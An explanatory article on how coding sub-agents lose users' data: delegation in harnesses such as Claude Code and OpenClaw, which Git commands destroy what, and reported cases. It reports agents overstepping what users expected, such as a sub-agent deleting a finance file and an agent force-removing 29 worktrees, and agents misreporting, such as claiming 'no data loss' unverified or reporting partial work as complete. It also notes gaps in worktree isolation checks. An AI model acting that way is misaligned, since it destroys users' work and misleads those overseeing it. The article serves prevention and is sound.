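# Data loss caused by coding sub-agents: how delegation enlarges an agent's mistakes

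## How coding agents delegate and what a Git repository can lose

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer to complete a programming task. Many coding agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each one part of the work. A sub-agent often acts on the same files as the agent that started it, but with less information about what the user wanted. Users have reported losing source files, unfinished work and even a project's recorded history to sub-agents. Most of these accounts come from the people who lost the data. How bad a loss is depends partly on how the agent delegates and partly on Git, the version-control system in which most programmers keep their code.

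### The model and its harness

A language model only produces text, so a second program, the harness, has to open, edit or delete files for it. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools (read a file, edit a file, run a shell command). The model responds with either prose or a tool call, a structured request to use one of those tools. The harness checks the call against its permission settings, asks the user for approval if the settings require it, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model then produces its next call, and a sizable programming task takes many such rounds. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one such harness, and the models that run in it are called Claude.

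The shell tool matters most for data loss. It lets a model run nearly any command the user could, with the user's access to the disk unless a permission rule or a sandbox (an enforced boundary on what a process can reach) restricts that access.

The whole conversation, from the first request to the latest test output, has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers measure that text in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long log file can use up much of the window. When the window fills, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary that leaves out some detail.

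### One delegation, step by step

Sub-agents are mainly a way around that limit. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic recommends using one when a side task would fill the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that nobody will need again.

Suppose a user asks for a fix to a failing payment test. Claude Code gives the main agent, the one the user talks to, short descriptions of the available sub-agents, and the main agent may decide on its own to delegate part of the job to one that matches the task. The user can also name a sub-agent, but the message still goes to the main agent, which writes the delegation brief, the text that tells the sub-agent what to do. So the sub-agent normally works from a paraphrase of the request. It starts with a fresh context that leaves out the earlier conversation, unless it is a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the full conversation.

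When the main agent delegates a task, the harness starts a second run of a model in the same working folder. By default, this sub-agent inherits the main agent's permission mode, which determines which actions can proceed without the user's approval, and most of its tools. It then makes its own rounds of tool calls. Anthropic withholds a few tools from every ordinary sub-agent, including the one the main agent uses to ask the user questions. Permission prompts still reach the user, but a sub-agent with ambiguous instructions can't ask what the user meant, so it has to guess or return the question in its report.

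By default, the sub-agent runs in the background while the user and the main agent do other work. When it finishes, the main agent receives its final report as a notification. Claude Code first scans the report for text that imitates the harness's own messages, and adds a header stating that any approval claimed in the report carries no authority from the user. The scan guards against planted instructions but does not check whether the sub-agent did the right thing. The sub-agent's commands and their output stay in a separate transcript, which the user can open but has no particular reason to.

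OCDevel, a programming podcast, cites an example from Anthropic's own walkthrough in which a research sub-agent read about 6,100 tokens of files and returned 420. That 93 per cent reduction works well for a search, but a clean-up report that left out as much might not mention that a folder was deleted.

Besides saving context, delegation lets several sub-agents work at the same time. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives a sample prompt in which one agent finds a program's interfaces, another describes its database and a third traces how users log in. Developers also define specialised roles, such as a code reviewer with its own instructions and a shorter list of tools, or send simple work to a cheaper model. The same article recommends scoping each task clearly and specifying what the sub-agent should return. For instance, it prefers "Explore how payments work"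 to "explore everything". A clear scope is useful for a search, but it matters more when the sub-agent is deleting something.

In Claude Code, a sub-agent can start its own sub-agents, up to three layers below the main conversation. By default, 20 can run at once, and the harness rejects any beyond that. Anthropic sets no limit on the total number started in a session.

### What Git keeps, and where

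Git records a project as a series of snapshots, called commits. *Reset Demystified*, a chapter of the handbook on Git's website, explains Git through three collections of files. The working tree is the folder on disk where people and agents edit. The index, or staging area, holds the proposed next commit, and `git add` copies a file's content into it. The third is the last commit, which Git finds through a pointer named HEAD. `git commit` turns the index into a permanent snapshot and moves the current branch, which is a movable name for a commit, forward to it.

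Apart from the working tree, nearly all of this is in a hidden folder named `.git` inside the project. The folder contains the object database, which stores the content of every commit and of every file that someone has staged. It also contains the index, the branch names and the reflog, a local record of the commits that HEAD has pointed to.

Work in the project folder can be committed, uncommitted or untracked. Committed work has a copy in the object database. Uncommitted work consists of edits made since the last commit to files that Git already tracks, and these edits exist only on disk unless someone has staged them. Untracked files have never been added to Git. They include new source files and files that Git ignores under the project's settings, which are mostly build products but often also local configuration and passwords.

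Committed work is hard to lose. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* demonstrates this on a test repository with five commits. A hard reset moves the branch back to the third commit, and the two newest disappear from the log because no branch leads to them any more, but they remain in the object database. The reflog lists the identifier of the newest commit, and creating a branch there brings both back. Even if that branch and the reflog are deleted, `git fsck --full`, which checks the database's integrity, lists the newest commit as "dangling", and creating a branch there recovers both commits again.

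This protection runs out eventually. Git collects garbage automatically once a repository holds around 7,000 loose objects or more than 50 packfiles, and it then removes objects that are a few months old and that no commit reaches. *recovery techniques*, an anonymous set of notes, gives the default life of a reflog entry as 90 days, or 30 days if the branch no longer reaches the commit. Someone can also remove abandoned commits immediately by deleting the reflog, which still points to them, and then running `git prune --expire now`. An agent that tidies a repository this way after an accidental reset can permanently delete the commits that the reset abandoned.

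A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. Developers push commits to it, and anyone who clones the repository downloads the project's entire history. If a project's `.git` folder disappears, a remote or a colleague's clone is often the only source of the history, and neither contains work that the project's owner never pushed.

A worktree offers much less protection than a second copy of the repository, though it looks like one. Git's manual describes it as an additional working tree attached to the same repository, which lets a developer have more than one branch checked out at a time. GitByBit's *git worktree* adds that each worktree has its own files and HEAD but shares one object database with the others, and gives an AI agent working alongside a person as a common use. Separate worktrees keep two agents from overwriting each other's open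 files, but they don't back up the history, because they all depend on the same `.git` folder.

### What the destructive commands remove

`git reset --hard` is the clearest example of how Git treats committed and uncommitted work differently. A reset has up to three steps. It moves the current branch to a chosen commit, then makes the index match that commit, and, only with `--hard`, makes the working tree match too.

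The manual page for `git reset` shows what each option does to a file that exists in four versions: A on disk, B in the index, C in the last commit and D in the commit to which the branch is moving. With `--soft`, A stays on disk and B stays in the index. With `--mixed`, the default, A stays on disk and D replaces B in the index. With `--hard`, D replaces all three. After a `--hard` reset, C is easy to recover because it remains in the object database as part of an old commit, and Git records the branch's previous position as ORIG_HEAD. B may remain in the database as an unnamed blob that `git fsck` can find. A no longer exists anywhere. Two more cautious options, `--keep` and `--merge`, would both have stopped with an error in this situation and changed nothing.

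Git's handbook calls the `--hard` option of `git reset` "one of the very few cases where Git will actually destroy data". A less obvious case is `git checkout` with a file path, which overwrites that file on disk without checking for uncommitted changes, although `git checkout` does check for them when switching branches.

`git clean` deletes untracked files, which a reset mostly leaves alone. According to Git's manual, it deletes nothing by default unless the command includes `-f` (force). Adding `-d` extends the deletion to untracked folders, and `-x` extends it to ignored files. With `-n`, the command only lists what it would delete. Requiring `-f` protects a person against careless typing but does little against a model that generates the command with the flag included. Neither the reflog nor `git fsck` can recover the deleted files, because they never entered the object database.

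The same manual page mentions using `-x` with `git reset` or `git restore` to get a pristine folder for testing a clean build. This is a common need, so an agent can end up running a highly destructive pair of commands by following Git's documentation.

`git rebase` replays the commits of one branch, one at a time, on top of another commit. If a commit conflicts with what is already there, the rebase stops, and Git's manual gives several ways to proceed. `--continue` resumes after someone has resolved the conflict, `--abort` returns the branch to where it started, and `--skip` continues without the current commit. After a skip, the rebase can finish normally even though that commit's changes are missing from the result. Skipping also discards any edits that someone had made on disk to resolve the conflict.

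These commands act on the local repository, while a force push changes the remote one. An ordinary push fails if the remote branch contains commits that the local branch lacks, but a force push replaces the remote branch anyway. Graphite, a company that sells code-review tools, points out that a local reset doesn't change the remote, and that the force push needed to make the remote match can affect other collaborators.

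Finally there is `rm -rf`, which belongs to the operating system and knows no commits or branches. It deletes everything under a path, without a prompt and without a recycle bin. What a user can recover afterwards depends on the command and on how far the work had got in Git:

| Command | What it destroys | Committed work | Uncommitted edits to tracked files | Untracked files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
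| `rm -rf` on working files | All files and folders under the path | Recoverable: `git restore` writes the files back | Lost, except versions already in the index | Lost |
| `rm -rf .git` | The history, index, reflog and branch names, for every attached worktree | Recoverable only from a remote or another clone, as far as someone had pushed it. Current files stay on disk | Stay on disk, but Git can no longer tell what changed | Stay on disk |
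| `git reset --hard` | The branch's position and the contents of the index and working tree | Recoverable through the reflog, ORIG_HEAD or `git fsck` until garbage collection | Lost. Staged versions may survive as fragments | Mostly untouched, though Git may overwrite some |
| `git clean -f` (with `-d`, `-x`) | Untracked files; with `-d` untracked folders, with `-x` ignored files | Untouched | Untouched | Lost |
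| `git rebase --skip` | One commit's changes in the rebased branch | Recoverable: `--abort` during the rebase, the reflog afterwards | Lost, including half-resolved conflicts | Mostly untouched |
| Force push | Commits that only the old remote branch reached | Recoverable from any clone that still holds them | Untouched | Untouched |

"Lost" here means that Git can't recover the data. A system backup or an editor's file history may still hold a copy. A single accident usually affects more than one row. If an agent runs `rm -rf` on the project folder itself, the command deletes `.git` along with the working files, so a quick repair with `git restore` is no longer possible.

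A Git handbook published by Packt recommends committing or stashing current work (a stash is a temporary store inside `.git` for unfinished changes) before attempting a repair. The usual fix for a bad reset is a second reset, which can wipe out anything the first one left or anything written since.

### Chance and impact

The expected loss from an agent's destructive mistakes during a task is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of such a mistake and *L* is the average loss when one happens. A clearer brief lowers *p*. A commit before the task begins doesn't change *p*, but it lowers *L*, often to a few minutes' work with the reflog. For example, `git reset --hard` erases an afternoon's edits if they are uncommitted, but almost nothing if everything in the folder is committed.

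Delegation can raise the chance of a destructive mistake, because a sub-agent works from a shorter account of the task and because there may be many sub-agents. If, for illustration, each of 20 sub-agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Real sub-agents are not independent, since they often run on the same model and follow briefs written by the same main agent. Their mistakes therefore probably cluster, so fewer sessions go wrong than the formula predicts, but when one does, several sub-agents may make the same mistake.

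The damage a command can do depends first on which files, branches and systems it can reach. A sub-agent that starts in the main agent's folder can reach the user's unfinished work there, and a force push spreads the damage to colleagues who never used the agent. Speed also matters. A person deleting folders by hand may notice something odd after the second one, but a single `rm -rf` can remove thousands of files in seconds. When several sub-agents run in the background, nobody may be reading their commands as they run.

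Delegation can also delay the discovery of a deletion. A user watching the main agent sees each command it runs. If a sub-agent three layers down deletes files, the user learns of it only if the deletion appears in that sub-agent's report, in the reports of the two sub-agents above it, and in what the main agent tells the user. Any of the four agents can leave it out. In the meantime, other agents keep building on the damaged files.

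The harm from noticing a loss late depends on whether the work was recoverable. The user has weeks, probably months, to recover committed work before Git's garbage collection deletes it. An uncommitted edit or an untracked file without a backup is unrecoverable by the time the command ends, so noticing within a minute saves only the files that the agent has not reached yet.

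## A clean-up task handed to a sub-agent without its context

The first case was a false alarm, but the sub-agent made a mistake that could have destroyed a month of its user's records. P, an anonymous systems engineer, describes it in a blog post titled *My AI Deleted My Expense Data (It Didn't)*. P spends evenings building a voice app for OpenClaw, a harness for personal AI agents, and works with an agent named Daneel. The post is P's own account and includes no outside confirmation.

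### What the sub-agent deleted

After days of fast work, P's workspace had scripts in three places, stray images, duplicate folders and 378 MB of leftover text-to-speech files. P asked Daneel to audit everything, propose a clean-up plan and carry it out. Daneel started a sub-agent, which audited 49 files, moved scripts, deleted images and leftovers, and merged duplicate folders. When P looked at the diff (the list of changes to the files), `expenses/2026-01/expenses.json` was gone. The expense tracker was one of the first real things P had built with Daneel.

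When P complained, Daneel checked twice and replied that the sub-agent had deleted a file in a format the tracker no longer used, and that the January transactions were now in `data/expenses/transactions/2026-01.jsonl`. P looked there and found every transaction, category and merchant mapping. The sub-agent had also removed two old folders, `receipts/` and `finance-vault/`. P considers them leftovers too, but doesn't mention comparing them with anything.

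The sub-agent had reported "no data loss". P calls this true "by luck, not by verification", because the sub-agent never compared the old file with the new one. If a single transaction had been missing from the new file, deleting the old one would have removed it from the workspace. The transaction might still have been recoverable, because Git probably held a copy of the old file. P's diff marked that file `deleted:`, which is how `git status` labels a missing file that Git tracks. Git may not have held copies of the images and audio files.

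P blames the chain of delegation. Daneel had helped build the expense system and knew that the data mattered, while a sub-agent started for one job saw only files and applied a general rule that old-format duplicates can be deleted. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses "agency loss" for cases where the conditions of delegation contribute to an agent departing from what its user authorised or expected. One of its examples is a generic assumption that overrides a preference that matters to a particular user.

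That explanation is plausible, but the post doesn't show whether it is correct. P does not quote the brief, and credits the clean-up plan to the sub-agent in one place and to Daneel in another. Daneel may well have mentioned the migration. Both files were also on disk, so the sub-agent could have compared them without knowing anything about P, though knowing that they were P's financial records might have made it more careful.

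OpenClaw's harness makes a loss of context likely. According to its documentation page *Sub-agents*, a sub-agent receives the instruction files `AGENTS.md` and `TOOLS.md` but not five others, including `USER.md`. By default it still has every tool except those for managing sessions and the system, so it can delete nearly as much as the main agent with much less context.

### What reaches a sub-agent in Claude Code

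Claude Code passes on somewhat more. An ordinary sub-agent starts with its own system prompt (standing instructions that define its role), the delegation brief, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the Git status taken at launch. The instruction files, named `CLAUDE.md`, contain rules written by the user or the team. Claude Code loads them from every level, including the user's personal file and any organisation-wide policy.

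Along with the conversation, a fork gets the main agent's system prompt, tools and model. By default, Claude can start one on its own.

| Available at startup | Ordinary sub-agent | Explore and Plan | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation brief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User's conversation with the main agent | No | No | Yes |
| Contents of files the main agent has read | No | No | Yes |
| `CLAUDE.md` instructions | Yes, unless its definition omits them | No | Yes |
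| Git status | Yes, a new snapshot | No | As in the main conversation |
| Auto memory (notes Claude keeps between sessions) | No | No | Yes |

Explore and Plan are built-in read-only sub-agents that search code and gather material for plans. Anthropic leaves out the project instructions to keep them fast and cheap, reasoning that the main agent still has the rules when it reads their results. It advises users to restate any rule the sub-agent must have, such as "ignore the `vendor/` directory". In a search, a missing rule usually wastes time at worst. But if Explore lists files to delete without seeing a rule that protects some of them, the main agent has to catch the error before acting on the list.

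So it matters where a user writes a constraint. An ordinary sub-agent receives `CLAUDE.md` word for word, but it sees a constraint typed into the chat only if the main agent copies it into the brief. The Git status is a poor substitute for either, because it lists changed and untracked files but normally omits ignored ones, and it doesn't show which files the user cares about.

A fork avoids the problem of copying. It also costs less than a fresh sub-agent when the task needs the same context, because it can reuse the main conversation's cached prompt. But if the harness has already summarised the early part of the conversation, the fork presumably inherits the summary, which may not include the user's exact words.

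### From a request to a command

A constraint can get lost without anyone deciding to ignore it, as in this constructed example. In June, a user wants to free disk space in a project where Git ignores the folders `build/` and `exports/`. Scripts generate most of the files in these folders, but the user corrected the March exports by hand in April.

| Step | Text | Constraint dropped at this step |
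|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Delete old generated files to free some space. Keep the March exports, I corrected those by hand. Show me the list first." | None |
| Main agent's plan | Find generated files older than 30 days in `build/` and `exports/`. Keep the March exports, delete the rest and report the space freed. | Showing the user the list |
| Delegation brief | "Delete generated files older than 30 days in `build/` and `exports/`. Report the space freed." | Keeping the March exports |
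| Sub-agent's command | `find build exports -type f -mtime +30 -delete` | Deleting only generated files |

Each line is a fairly natural shortening of the one above it. The main agent might leave the March exception out of the brief because it expects to deal with it later. The sub-agent has no label that separates generated files from edited ones, so it treats everything in the two folders as generated. The plan also adds a 30-day cutoff that the user never mentioned. The command deletes the March files because nobody has changed them since April. Git never stored those files, so it can't restore them. The sub-agent can then truthfully report how much space it freed.

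*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build AI agents, measured how often a main agent fails to pass on something it knows to a sub-agent. In the test system, the main agent delegates coding work through two free-text fields, one for the task and one for context, and each call starts a new conversation. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent), the main agent had the name of a required data field but did not include it in any call to a sub-agent. The benchmark counts these cases separately from those where the main agent never obtained the name, or where the sub-agent received it and still made an error.

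These omissions were concentrated in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the omissions, because complicated builds may both lose more details and score worse for other reasons. The count excludes requirements that reached the sub-agent in garbled form. A missing field name is also different from a missing prohibition, so 9.9 per cent isn't an estimate of how often clean-up briefs omit a warning. The result does show that main agents can fail to pass on details they have, even when told to include relevant context, as they were here.

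*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) also lists missing task requirements among the failures in long coding jobs. An agent can add errors to a brief as well as leave out facts. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, found that models sometimes add unsupported information to the queries they delegate, although this problem isn't unique to delegation.

### What a good brief contains

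Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, recommends that every brief state the exact question, which files, sources, tools and actions the sub-agent may use, the format of the result, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The handbook warns against ever delegating "fix everything". P's instruction to clean up the workspace and audit everything was almost as broad, and if Daneel passed it on in similar words, the sub-agent had to set its own limits.

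For the disk-space job, a brief that follows Soldani's list could read:

> Which files in `build/` and `exports/` can the project's scripts regenerate exactly? You may read both folders and the scripts. Do not delete, move or change anything, and do not run the scripts. Return each path with the script that produces it and your evidence that nobody has edited the file since the script generated it. If you can't tell, mark the file "unknown" instead of guessing. The task is complete when every file is either on that list or marked "unknown".

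The sub-agent now only answers a question, and the main agent, which has read the user's request, decides what to do with the answer. The main agent can take the March exports off the list even if the sub-agent missed the manual corrections, then show the user what remains. After the scare, P similarly proposed that sub-agents suggest deletions for Daneel to review. P also wanted the sub-agent to compare old and new files first and to move files to the trash instead of deleting them.

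Some harnesses build part of this into their prompts and tools. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a delegation prompt that favours small code changes within a clear write scope and has the sub-agent list file paths. The prompt also tells the main agent to keep a task if it is tightly coupled to other work or too difficult to delegate well, as is a clean-up that depends on what the user said an hour ago.

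*LCM* (2026) describes a system for managing an agent's context. To prevent endless chains of delegation, the system requires a sub-agent that delegates further to fill in two fields, one for the work it is handing over and one for the work it is keeping. The main agent is exempt, so the requirement doesn't cover the first hand-off, when the main agent turns a user's request into a brief.

Even a good brief can't rule out a mistake, because a sub-agent with shell access can still delete files after reading an instruction not to. Soldani classifies instructions as advisory, unlike permission rules and sandboxes, which the system enforces.

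### Why the main agent should check the diff

In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes building five versions of a vector-drawing application with Claude Code in about 120 evening hours. One of the project's rules is that "subagent summaries describe intent, not effect", so Hickey recommends checking the diff. Hickey found that the AI occasionally reported a task as complete when the work was partial or had broken something else. These observations come from one developer using two Claude models in April and May 2026, and Hickey does not say how often the incorrect reports occurred.

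There is still reason to expect the pattern, because a sub-agent can report only what is in its context, and a successful `rm` normally prints nothing. A sub-agent that mistakenly believes it is deleting duplicates may see no evidence of the mistake, and it will then report that it removed duplicates. Git computes a diff from the files themselves, so the sub-agent's beliefs don't affect it.

The harness's status message doesn't solve this, because OpenClaw marks a run as successful based on how it ended, without checking the work. It then gives the main agent the sub-agent's last visible message and tells the main agent to rewrite it in its normal voice. The main agent may therefore tell a user there was "no data loss" without having verified anything. Reports can also omit failures. In an example from *Lost in Delegation*, a sub-agent could not open a World Bank page because of the site's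 rules on automated access. The main agent would learn this only if the sub-agent reported it.

The main agent can check a sub-agent's changes without using much of its own context. `git diff --name-status` prints one line per changed file and marks deletions with a D. If the main agent records the current commit before delegating and compares against it afterwards, the list also includes deletions of tracked files that the sub-agent committed. The main agent can then compare the paths with those the brief allowed and open the full diff for any that look wrong.

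A diff doesn't show whether a deletion matters, which is why P panicked for ten minutes. Daneel could explain the missing file because it knew about the migration, which is a good reason to have the agent with the most context check deletions. A diff also misses untracked and ignored files, including the March exports in the constructed example. For those, the main agent needs lists of the files before and after the job, or the sub-agent has to move files to a holding folder where someone can inspect them before they're deleted.

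### When a fresh context helps

Giving every sub-agent the whole conversation would not be a good general fix. *CodeDelegator* (2026) proposes the opposite, a coding agent that starts each subtask with only a specification and the inputs it needs. In its pilot study, longer contexts correlated with lower success on both easy and hard tasks, though a long context may partly be the result of a run that was already going badly. Still, Hickey saw something similar in sessions of more than a few hours, when the AI lost track of earlier decisions and reintroduced patterns that Hickey had already rejected. A main agent may also overlook the user's warning in a very long conversation.

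A fresh sub-agent is most useful for independent review. An agent that has spent an hour arguing for a design is likely to accept the same arguments when it checks the result, and a fork inherits all of them. Soldani therefore recommends a fork for continuing a line of reasoning and a fresh sub-agent for checking it. Claude may choose a fork for a review, so the handbook advises users to @-mention the reviewer, which ensures that sub-agent runs. The reviewer is still not fully independent, because by default it reads the same project instructions and runs on the same model.

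Fresh reviewers also make mistakes that informed ones would avoid. In Hickey's project, a sub-agent flagged a line of Swift code as a bug because it didn't consider another file, where the application created and owned the object. The code was correct, and following the advice would have broken it. Hickey checked first, so the false report caused no damage. A sub-agent that missed the same context and had permission to delete could have removed something the project needed before anyone could check.

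## Sub-agents in separate worktrees that committed deletions

A sub-agent in its own worktree edits its own copy of the files, so its mistakes should stay out of the user's folder. But they can still reach the user's branch when someone merges the sub-agent's commits. In April 2026, a user reported in issue 45108 on Claude Code's public tracker that this had happened three times in two days.

### What the user reported

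The user was running Claude Code 2.1.92 with Claude Opus 4.6 on Linux, along with GSD (Get Shit Done), a framework that divides a coding project into phases and has sub-agents called executors carry out the plans for each phase. According to *GSD running phases in parallel*, GSD groups a phase's plans into waves, runs the waves one after another, and gives each executor its own worktree. The planning documents sit in the same repository as the code.

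The executors committed the tests and code they had been assigned. The same commits deleted more than 20 files from earlier phases, including production source code, and made unwanted changes to shared planning files such as `ROADMAP.md`.

The reporter corrected part of the account after reading the reflog. The commits had come from worktree branches and reached the user's branch through fast-forward merges. Git can fast-forward when the incoming branch already contains every commit on the receiving branch. It then points the receiving branch to the newer commit without combining any files.

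The user could recover all the deleted files from earlier Git commits. But until someone noticed the deletions, the next wave of executors would build on a project with missing files.

### How a test commit can delete other files

When a sub-agent starts from an old version of the project, merging its work does not make Git replace the new version with the old one, as a small constructed repository shows. An outdated worktree alone therefore does not explain the data loss.

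The default branch ends at commit A. The user has since been working on a branch named `feature`, whose latest commit, B, adds `billing.py` and `plan-1.md` and updates `ROADMAP.md`. The main agent asks a sub-agent to write `test_app.py`, but the sub-agent's worktree starts from A.

Suppose the sub-agent writes the test and commits it there. The new commit, C, has A as its parent and contains neither `billing.py` nor `plan-1.md`. When the main agent merges C into `feature`, Git performs a three-way merge, which compares both branches with their latest common commit, A, and combines what each has changed since. `feature` added two files and updated a third, and the sub-agent added a test. Neither removed anything, so the merge keeps all of these changes. The sub-agent may have written code that duplicates `billing.py`, which it couldn't see, but it hasn't deleted the file.

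Git also can't fast-forward `feature` to C, because C's history doesn't include B. In issue 45108 Git did fast-forward, so the executors' branches must have contained the earlier phases' commits, and a later commit on those branches must have deleted the files.

Running `git reset --soft B` in the outdated worktree sets up such a commit, because it moves the sub-agent's branch to B but leaves A's files on disk and in the index. Git now lists `billing.py` and `plan-1.md` as staged deletions and the old text of `ROADMAP.md` as a staged edit. The sub-agent adds its test and commits. The new commit, D, has B as its parent but contains only A's files and the test.

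| File | In A | In B | `feature` after merging C | `feature` after merging D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `app.py` | Present | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `ROADMAP.md` | Old text | New text | New text | Old text |
| `billing.py` | Absent | Present | Present | Deleted |
| `plan-1.md` | Absent | Present | Present | Deleted |
| `test_app.py` | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |

Merging D is a fast-forward, so Git reports no conflict. If `feature` had gained another commit in the meantime, Git would have done a three-way merge with B as the common commit, and would still have applied D's deletions as ordinary changes. It would have reported a conflict only if the new commit had changed one of the deleted files, and people rarely edit the finished code of an earlier phase.

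After `git reset --mixed B`, the index matches B and the old files remain only on disk. The sub-agent then commits the deletions only if it stages everything, for instance with `git add -A`.

### Possible causes

A startup step in GSD could produce the soft-reset version. Executors' worktrees were branching from the default branch instead of the user's current branch, so GSD checked the starting point and moved the executor's branch if it was wrong. An earlier form of this step used `--soft`. GSD 1.35.0, released in April 2026, listed a fix that uses `--hard` so that the files move with the branch. A hard reset is safer here because a new worktree has no unfinished work to lose.

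This explanation accounts for the deletions, the altered `ROADMAP.md` and the fast-forward. It is still a hypothesis about issue 45108, because a mixed reset and a careless `git add -A` could produce the same result. An executor's transcript would show which commands it ran.

GSD's current instructions for executors also attribute an earlier loss to `git clean` and forbid the command inside a worktree. According to them, a new worktree branch lacks the feature branch's commits, so Git treats the files from those commits as untracked, `git clean` deletes them, and the merge carries the deletions to the main branch. That can't be the full explanation, because deleting a file that Git doesn't track on the sub-agent's branch leaves no deletion to commit. Something else has to move the branch to a commit that contains the file and then stage the file's deletion.

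Anthropic's documentation on worktrees doesn't discuss a case like this one. It does describe a default that makes one more likely.

### How Claude Code isolates a sub-agent

A user can ask Claude to use worktrees for its agents, or add `isolation: worktree` to a sub-agent's definition to make this permanent. By default, the new worktree starts from the remote's copy of the repository's default branch. In a project where each phase builds on the last, the worktree therefore lacks any phase the user has committed only locally or on a feature branch.

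Setting `worktree.baseRef` to `"head"` makes the worktree start from the user's current commit instead, and Anthropic recommends this for sub-agents that need work in progress. A framework would also no longer need to move the branch afterwards. *Worktree Isolation* points out that the worktree still won't include the user's uncommitted edits. A user who wants a sub-agent to see them has to commit them first.

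Claude Code blocks several routes from the worktree back to the main checkout, which is the user's original working tree:

- Its file-editing tools can't change files there.
- A shell command can't run there, or in a folder whose location Claude Code can't verify.
- A command can't redirect Git there, for example with `git -C`.
- Claude Code refuses a command if it can't tell from the text that any Git operation stays inside the worktree.

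Only the working-folder check applies to PowerShell. None of the checks tracks which files a shell command writes. Anthropic gives the example of `cp`, which can overwrite a file in the main checkout without running Git there. An `rm` with a full path to the user's folder would presumably pass these checks too, though a permission rule or a sandbox might stop it.

When a sub-agent finishes without changing anything, Claude Code removes its worktree. Otherwise the worktree stays until a periodic sweep, which removes only worktrees that are older than a set number of days and have no changed files, untracked files or unpushed commits. While an agent is running, a lock keeps other clean-up from removing its worktree. Anthropic's list of protected work doesn't include ignored files, so a sub-agent shouldn't leave its only copy of a result in an ignored folder.

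These rules govern Claude Code's own clean-up, but a model with shell access can also remove worktrees itself. Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees* gives a first-hand account. After using `git worktree remove --force` on one broken worktree, Claude mentioned that about 30 had accumulated and offered to remove the ones the user no longer needed. The user agreed, expecting it to work out which were stale and perhaps show a list. Claude ran a loop that removed every worktree with `--force`, which overrides Git's refusal to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes. The branches and their commits normally survive such a removal, but uncommitted edits are deleted with the folder.

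A harness can also delete work without any mistake by the model. In *Cursor's WorktreeManager force-deleted my git branch when cleaning up agent worktrees*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that its clean-up deleted every branch containing a certain commit. This included the branch the user had started from, because a branch contains all the commits in its history. The user wrote the report with AI assistance but claims to have confirmed the details. The user could probably recover the branch through the reflog.

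### What remains at the merge

Separate worktrees keep the agents' changes apart only until their branches are merged. Claude Code doesn't merge a sub-agent's branch automatically, so the user, the main agent or a framework such as GSD has to do it.

In lecture slides on Git, UT Austin recommends letting agents work in parallel and merging their branches one at a time. Git fast-forwards to the first agent's branch, the second agent rebases onto the result, and Git fast-forwards again. This puts each agent's changes on top of the current project, but a rebase replays a commit's deletions along with its additions, so `billing.py` still disappears if D goes through this process.

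Other systems update the worktree before the agent starts. Marcus' *Git Worktree Isolation* (2026) describes a system in which one agent's task often depends on another's. For example, an agent that tests a time widget needs the code from the agent that built it, so merging only at the end would be too late. Marcus therefore merges the main branch into an agent's worktree before each task. Unlike a soft reset, a merge updates the files and the index along with the history, and it stops if changes conflict.

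The risk also depends on whether an agent or a fixed procedure carries out the merge. *Agentic Worktree feature is Dangerous* is a Cursor user's account of an agent that created an unexpected commit while merging a developer's worktree, which deployed unfinished work to production. An earlier version of Cursor used a fixed procedure to merge, which the user considered safe. The user's company commits straight to its main branch and deploys from it automatically, so nobody could review the commit before it went live, and a deletion would have gone live just as quickly.

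Even before the merge, all the worktrees of a repository share one Git stash, so GSD forbids its executors to use it. An executor that runs `git stash` with nothing to save and then runs `git stash pop` can pull another agent's unfinished work into its own files. GSD also forbids executors to undo a mistaken commit to the main branch by moving the branch back, because this would also remove from the branch any later commits by another agent or the user.

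### Checks before a merge

GSD's instructions require executors to stage files by name and never use `git add .` or `git add -A`. In the constructed example, this keeps the deletions out of the commit after a mixed reset, because they exist only on disk. It doesn't help after a soft reset, because the deletions are already in the index when the sub-agent adds its test.

An agent can also commit deletions when it shares an index with other agents. *I told a sub-agent to check before committing minutes later I didn't* (2026) is a first-hand account in which the author added two files and committed, and the commit also included 32 files that two other agents had staged for deletion. A few minutes earlier, the author had told a sub-agent in its brief to run `git status` and `git diff --cached` before any commit, to prevent this. The second command prints what the next commit will change, so it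 would have shown the 32 deletions. Naming the files in the commit command also prevents the problem. After `git add test_app.py`, the command `git commit -m "Add test" -- test_app.py` commits only that file and ignores whatever else is staged.

GSD has also added a check after each commit:

`git diff --diff-filter=D --name-only HEAD~1 HEAD`

It compares the new commit with the one before and prints the name of every deleted file. For D it would print `billing.py` and `plan-1.md`. Under GSD, the executor should revert unexpected deletions and explain intended ones in its summary. But the command only prints a warning, and the agent that made the mistake decides whether the deletion was intended. The check also misses `ROADMAP.md`, which D changes back to its old text but doesn't delete.

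A check before the merge can cover both problems, if the main agent or a script compares every changed path with the assignment. If the sub-agent's branch is called `agent-1`, the command is:

`git diff --name-status feature...agent-1`

With three dots, Git compares the sub-agent's branch with the latest commit it shares with `feature`, so it lists only what the branch itself has changed. For D, it lists two deletions, one modification and one new file, although the assignment was to add a single file. For the harmless commit C, it lists only the new test. With two dots, Git compares the ends of the two branches directly, so C would also appear to delete `billing.py`. A reviewer who saw many such false alarms might start to ignore real deletions.

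The rule can then be to reject any branch that changes or deletes a path outside the assignment. A refactoring task may need to delete files, but the brief can list them in advance, or the main agent can ask the user about any it doesn't list. A script can enforce the rule without relying on a model's judgement. It should run as part of whatever starts the merge, because Git's pre-merge hook doesn't run for a fast-forward, which creates no merge commit.

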